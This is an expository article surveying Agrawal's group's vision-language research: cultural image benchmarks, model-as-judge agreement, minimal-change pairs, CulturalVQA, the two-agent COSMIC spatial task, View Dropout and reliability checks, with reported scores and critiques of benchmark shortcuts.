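Judging a generated image can be even harder, because people expect some things that the prompt doesn't mention. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), including Agrawal, wrote 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in ten countries. One prompt explicitly asks for a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, where people would also implicitly expect the sacred fire and the priest.

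The researchers drew the prompts from a reference work on cultural norms, with help from language models, and kept those that at least two of three local reviewers approved. Four then-current image generators produced 3,637 images. Three people from the relevant country rated each image and said what was missing.

Raters gave less than full marks for matching the prompt in 44% of cases. Of these, 50.3% had only explicit faults, 31.2% had only implicit faults and 17.9% had both. In total, explicit faults appear in 68% of the imperfect ratings and implicit faults in 49%. The paper's abstract gives these two rates, which a reader could mistake for shares of all images. As shares of all ratings, they are about 30% and 22%.

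The kind of fault varied by country. Raters in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil mostly found fault with things the prompt had named, while raters in Japan and Iran mostly pointed to problems with things it hadn't, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes. OpenAI's GPT-Image matched the prompts best, averaging 0.85 out of 1, and the openly available model Flux scored lowest, at 0.63.

Nayak and colleagues then compared automatic metrics with the raters' scores. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to evaluate images, had the highest correlation on how well images matched the prompt, at 0.31. VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o to produce a score and a reason, reached 0.30. Both are low, but two people's ratings of the same images correlated at only 0.38, so a metric could hardly do much better. For image quality, a metric built to measure it had a correlation of about zero.

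VIEScore's reasons were worse than its scores. Language models also rated how well the reasons matched the faults people had named, giving an average of 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers checked 100 of these ratings by hand.

### How far to trust a model as judge

One objection to LAVE and VIEScore is that they replace one unreliable scorer with another. Mañas and colleagues acknowledged that a language model can carry biases from its training data, and that their human graders could be biased too. Their main defence was to compare the model's scores with human ones, including on answers from a model and a dataset they had not used while designing LAVE. This supports using LAVE for short answers with human references, but it provides little evidence about judging images without references.

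For images, Nayak and colleagues tried to improve VIEScore by giving it the guidelines they had written for people, but its correlation rose only from 0.30 to 0.32. Training helped more. UnifiedReward reached 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from, even though its training did not focus on culture. Adding cultural details to the weakest prompts also raised the images' average VIEScore from 7.3 to 8.4. This is limited evidence that the images improved, because VIEScore's reasons had matched people's so poorly.

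The problem persists in more recent models. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture from American and Chinese settings. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated the same images. Annotators agreed well within each group, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated. For instance, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

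The models rarely used the bottom of the five-point scale. On the 213 items that the American group rated 2 or lower, they gave ratings that low only 10% to 24% of the time. Overall, their ratings were closer to the Chinese group's, with an average error of 1.03 points, than to the American group's, with 1.37. They leaned toward the Chinese group partly because of which items were chosen, since that group gave higher ratings on many of the disputed images. Telling a model to answer as an American reduced this lean but didn't remove it, and showing a model five rated examples increased it.

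Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately, because a single figure for agreement with people would hide all this. If the two groups disagree, no judge can match both, and an average of their ratings may not represent either group.

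## What does Agrawal test now that models see much better?

Agrawal has made three statements since late 2024 about how well models see, and they seem to conflict. In the abstract for a December 2024 talk, Agrawal wrote that even large models such as GPT-4V and Gemini struggled to count objects and understand spatial relationships, and had too little knowledge of different cultures. Agrawal listed the same weaknesses in November 2025, in the summary for another talk, Wilfrid Laurier University's *Reasoning, Data-efficiency and Alignment in VLMs* (2025), and wrote that models "still fail embarrassingly" on such tasks. In the interview with Scallan eleven weeks later, Agrawal said that models were once poor at basic perception but that "these skills have been mastered".

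In the interview, Agrawal also asks how models can work across cultures and whether they can learn from less data, since university labs can't afford to train on billions of examples. Another interest is embodied AI, which controls a body such as a robot's. A language model can list the steps for making an omelette, but such models have not yet helped a robot learn how hard to grip an egg.

The statements are mostly consistent if "basic perception" means recognising objects and their properties. All three treat culture as unsolved. Counting and spatial relations are harder to reconcile, since many people would call counting chairs a basic skill, and a paper from Agrawal's group still listed counting among models' weaknesses in April 2026. Agrawal made the remark about mastery while looking back over ten years of progress. It is reasonable as a comparison with the models of 2015 but too strong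 as a description of models in 2026.

### VisMin: changing one thing at a time

The image pairs in VQA v2.0 could reveal that a model was ignoring the image, but the two photos often differed in several ways, so a mistake did not show which skill was missing. *VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024), which Agrawal co-authored, uses minimal-change pairs, in which two images and their captions differ in only one respect: an object, an attribute such as colour, a count or a position.

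For objects and attributes, the researchers started from COCO photos. A language model proposed an edit to the caption, such as changing "A dog in the middle of the couch" to "A doll in the middle of the couch", and an image generator repainted only the part of the photo that showed the dog. Ordinary image generators of the time could not control counts and positions precisely. To test those, the language model wrote a new caption and a layout, for example a plate of cookies with a cup of coffee to its right, and a generator that follows layouts drew the scene. The researchers then swapped the two items, or erased one or more objects to change the count.

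Most of the results were unusable. As a first filter, a language model wrote questions about each edit and a vision-language model answered them from the new image. The researchers threw out the 75% of images that led to wrong answers. Crowdworkers then checked the rest in four steps, and at least four of five had to agree at each step. They judged whether the images looked natural and matched their captions, whether the image had changed only as intended, whether the edit instruction altered one thing, and whether the new caption did too. Only 26% of the synthetic images passed the crowdworkers' first step, mainly because many looked unnatural. The final benchmark has 2,084 pairs.

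A model gets the text score for a pair if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image score if it picks the right image for both captions. It gets the group score only if it does both. Random guessing earns 25% on each of the first two and 16.7% on the group score. These are the group scores from 2024:

| | Objects | Attributes | Counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.1% | 76.9% | 86.4% | 76.2% |
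| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 87.1% | 68.4% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 78.8% | 72.5% | 37.5% | 9.8% |
| CLIP (a large version) | 78.1% | 57.8% | 18.2% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o already beat the crowdworkers on objects and attributes, but every model was behind them on counting and spatial relations. CLIP's 1.5% is far below chance, which is what one would expect from a model that ignores position. Such a model tends to pick the same caption for both images and so gets one wrong, whereas random guessing sometimes gets both right.

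GPT-4o's spatial result is less clear. It picked the right captions in 89% of the spatial pairs, compared with 82% for people, but the right images in only 50%. It may have struggled more with comparing two images than with telling left from right. Awal and colleagues suspected a similar problem in other models, which had little training on several images at once.

They also made 64,392 training examples using the same process, but without the human checks. Training on these raised the group score of Idefics2, an open model, from 4.8% to 69.3% on spatial relations and from 47.0% to 80.5% on counting. CLIP improved on counting but not on spatial relations. The training examples came from the same generators as the test, so some of the gain could reflect familiarity with this kind of image. However, both models also improved on most of the other benchmarks the researchers tried.

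### Shortcuts in tests of fine detail

Tests like this can have shortcuts of their own. In 2025, researchers examined 17 benchmarks of compositional understanding, the ability to tell how objects, attributes and relations combine in a scene, including the well-known SugarCREPE and VALSE. Simple programs that ignored the image and looked only at a caption's length or how likely its wording was did about as well as CLIP. They succeeded because the way people had built the tests left systematic differences between correct and incorrect items.

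To earn VisMin's text score, a program must choose the right caption for each of two similar images. As with the pairs in VQA v2.0, a program that ignores the image can't get both right, so its text score is zero. A program that ignores the caption gets an image score of zero for the same reason.

Models could still take a subtler shortcut on the object and attribute pairs. In each pair, one image is an untouched photo with a caption written by a person, while the other has a repainted patch and a caption edited by a language model. A model that picks up traces of editing could match the edited caption to the edited image without recognising the object. The human checks make this less likely but don't rule it out. The counting and spatial pairs offer fewer such clues because both images are synthetic. The shortcut is therefore some reason to doubt the high scores on objects and attributes,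 but it can't explain why models did badly on the rest.

### CulturalVQA: questions for insiders

Recognising an object is often not enough to know what it means to the people who use it. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), which Agrawal also co-authored, tests this with CulturalVQA, a set of 2,378 questions about images from 11 countries.

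The team first had GPT-4 write the questions. GPT-4 then scored above 90% on those for India, Germany and Poland, and the team found that the questions required only a rough understanding of the image and hardly touched on culture. The team therefore turned to people from each country instead. The crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk had almost no active workers outside the United States, Canada, India and Brazil, so the team also recruited through Mila and Masakhane, a community that helped find African annotators.

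The writers had to ask questions that people from their culture could answer easily but outsiders could not. Each question had to require the image and have a single correct answer, and according to Agrawal's slides, it also could not rest on a stereotype. In one example from Turkey, the question is what a bride-to-be adds to her suitor's drink when he asks for her family's blessing, and the answer is salt. Answers had to use the local term where English has no real equivalent, such as "naan" rather than "Indian bread".

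A language model graded the answers using LAVE, the metric from Agrawal's group. The table shows the scores of GPT-4o, the best model overall, and of the best open model for each country, all from 2024:

| Country | GPT-4o | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76.4% | 54.4% |
| Canada | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| India | 69.7% | 53.9% |
| United States | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| China | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Germany | 61.5% | 51.3% |
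| Turkey | 59.9% | 41.4% |
| Iran | 57.4% | 30.4% |
| Ethiopia | 56.4% | 26.6% |
| Rwanda | 46.4% | 28.7% |
| Nigeria | 43.3% | 33.9% |

The gap between regions is large, especially for open models, but the raw scores overstate it because people in some countries also agree with one another less often. People from Nigeria and Rwanda scored only 62% and 56% by the same measure. Asked for the local name of a drum, Nigerians gave both a Yoruba word and an Igbo one. Awal and colleagues acknowledge that a country is a crude stand-in for a culture. A regional gap remained when they compared GPT-4o with people from the same country. It was less than 7 points behind for Canada and the United States and more than 13 behind for Iran, Nigeria, India, Turkey and Ethiopia.

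*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) criticizes existing cultural benchmarks for measuring knowledge of objects, places and practices but not how culture shapes the way people think and interact. This criticism is fair for many of the questions, though about 44% of CulturalVQA concerns rituals and traditions, and the salt question is about a social custom.

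Later tests have also found weaknesses. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that models did worse on everyday cultural knowledge when questions were reworded. *VULCA-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found, in a pilot study of art criticism from eight traditions, that models consistently had more trouble interpreting a work than describing it. These tests use different questions and models, so they can't show how far the 2024 regional gap has closed.

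### COSMIC: two models in one room

Two friends trying to meet in a large park can work out where each of them is by talking. One might be by a lamp post next to the fountain, while the other can see the fountain and a tall tree. *Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which Agrawal also co-authored, turns this problem into a benchmark called COSMIC.

Two copies of the same model each receive a different view of one computer-generated room. One copy, the Answerer, also gets a question and can exchange messages with the other, the Helper, for up to ten rounds before answering. The 1,250 questions cover five tasks: finding an object that appears in both views, counting objects across the views without counting any twice, judging which object is nearest to or farthest from another, giving the direction of an object that the Answerer can't see, and deciding whether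 a map of the room is correct.

The researchers guarded against the old problem of guessable questions by giving a strong model only the Answerer's view and dropping any question it got right in all three tries. Otherwise, a model might guess where a coffee table is, for example, because sofas usually face one.

In March 2026 they reported that pairs of people got 95.2% right on a subset of 250 questions, while the best model, Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking, got 71.8%. Guessing would give 30%. Developers have released stronger models since, so the gap may now be smaller. Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking scored 92.0% at finding shared objects on the full benchmark, but only 46.2% on directions. On the maps, people scored 94%, while even the best models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Letting models reason at length before each message helped with shared objects and distances, but not with directions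 or maps.

The conversation itself caused part of the trouble. Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking scored 78.4% when one copy saw both views and 68.1% when two copies had to talk. People used about 200 words per conversation, and models used more than twice as many. People also recovered from 79% of their mistakes, compared with 28% for the best model, though another Gemini model made these judgments.

The researchers then read 150 conversations in which Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking failed. Only 19.7% of the errors were perceptual, such as missing an object or getting its colour wrong. Another 46.1% came from failing to match objects between the views, and the rest, about a third, came from misjudging the layout. This partly supports Agrawal's remark in the interview, but the researchers had left out objects that were small, indistinct or partly hidden, so perception was easier here than in an ordinary photo.

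### Making models use the images they generate

Sikarwar and colleagues suggested that models may need to use images instead of words to reason about space. Some models can already generate an image as part of their reasoning, such as a panorama that joins two views of a room. But do they use that image to work out their answer?

With ordinary training, models hardly use the images they draw to help them answer. In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, an open model that produces both text and images, to draw an image before answering. When they removed the drawing at the answering stage, accuracy barely changed. The model had learned to produce a plausible image but still answered from the original views.

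During training, their remedy, View Dropout, hides a rectangle covering half of one view from the part of the model that writes the answer. The part that draws still receives both views in full, so the missing information can reach the answer only through the drawing. Using View Dropout from the start made learning collapse, so the researchers left the views intact for the first 500 training steps and phased it in over the next 1,500.

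Agrawal, also an author of this paper, had studied a similar problem in 2016, when models often reached an answer before the question was complete. Yang and colleagues say their method removes a shortcut. This shortcut is less harmful than the 2016 one because the original views, unlike a question's wording, are good evidence. It matters mostly to people who take the drawing as an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

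Mistakes in a drawing can also carry over into the answer when a model relies on it. The researchers found that views from above contained useful information, but models could not learn to draw them well. Panoramas worked best. The best version, trained on about 8,000 questions about synthetic rooms, beat the original BAGEL by 6.7 points across five benchmarks of real scenes. View Dropout accounts for only part of that gain, which also includes the benefits of the extra training and of drawing at all.

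### Training a model to find another's weak points

VisMin, CulturalVQA and COSMIC all test weaknesses that researchers chose in advance. People are slow to find weaknesses and tend to notice the most prominent things in a picture, and a fixed test can't adapt to the model being tested. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (2026), Jain, Yang and colleagues, with Agrawal as last author, therefore used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model to search for weaknesses. In RL, a model tries things and a reward makes the successful ones more likely.

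Three models take part. A questioner looks at a photo and writes questions about it, a target model answers them, and a verifier judges both. Only the questioner learns. In simplified notation, its reward for a question is

reward = a × (novelty + rarity) × valid × wrong − b × (1 − valid)

Here "valid" is 1 if the question is grammatical, asks one thing, requires the image and has an unambiguous answer, and 0 otherwise. "Wrong" is 1 if the target answers incorrectly. Novelty measures how much the question differs in meaning from those the target has already failed on the same photo. Rarity is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier failed questions that began with the same two words. If nine failed questions began with "How many", the next question that begins that way has a rarity of 0.1. The constants a and b set how much each part counts.

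The reward needed its rarity term as well as its novelty term to keep the questions varied. Without the rarity term, the questioner kept asking the same type of question because the target was bad at it. The target failed 56.5% of the questions, which covered 118 skills. With the full reward, the failure rate fell to 47.6% and the number of skills covered rose to 131.

The untrained questioner had caused failures on 32.2% of its valid questions, and the best method without reinforcement learning on 39.9%. Questions also became more complex during training, such as one about which traffic light was immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. An independent model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded these results, and people agreed with it on 75% of the answers they checked. Some of the supposed failures may therefore be grading errors, although the human study supported the ranking of the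 methods.

In the April 2026 version, Jain and colleagues report 36 "novel failure modes". These are skills, such as prominence detection, threat assessment and path tracking, that appeared in the trained questioner's questions but not in those of the comparison methods. A language model helped sort and name the skills, so the exact number depends on how finely it divided them. The target did not necessarily always lack a listed skill, because skills were counted by the questions that called for them.

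All three models tested were small and open, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Faced with the same questioner, the smallest failed 47.6% of the time and the largest, which was also the newest, failed 29.4%. On questions involving negation, the smallest failed more than 55% and the largest fewer than 8%, but signs and logos remained hard for all three. The researchers leave large commercial models to future work, so these results provide little evidence about the models most people use. Other groups are pursuing the same goal. For example, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026) study models in safety-critical uses in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*.

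### When to trust an answer

A user who knows that a model is weak at counting still can't tell whether a particular count is right. In the December 2024 abstract, Agrawal names "building reliable and safe multimodal models" as one of the field's challenges, and the biography for the 2025 talk lists "reliable, explainable and safe multimodal AI" among Agrawal's research themes. Agrawal does not define "safe" in either place. In the work on reliability, "reliable and safe" means in practice that a person can depend on a model's output about an image.

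*Decompose and Compare Consistency* (2024), from Agrawal's group, presents DeCC, a method for estimating how reliable a model's answer is. DeCC splits a question into simpler sub-questions and checks whether the model's original answer is consistent with the answers to these. If they conflict, the user has a reason to distrust the original answer. The researchers found that DeCC gave more accurate estimates of reliability, but that the best way to compare the answers depended on how capable the model was.

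Agrawal's slides from about 2024 show a related method, then still in progress, that is also meant to correct the answer. In one example, the model LLaVA was asked which of two pairs of magnets had the stronger force between them, and it wrongly answered that the forces were equal. Another component gave this answer a confidence of 45% and marked it unreliable. A language model then generated questions about whether the magnets were the same size and shape, whether they attracted or repelled each other, and which pair was closer together. Given the answers, LLaVA chose the right pair. The method raised LLaVA's accuracy by 4.4 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks.

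If a model misjudges which magnets are closer, its answers to the main question and the sub-questions may be consistent but all wrong. Consistency checks are likely to work best when the model can see the parts of a problem but fails to put them together, as Gemini often did in COSMIC.
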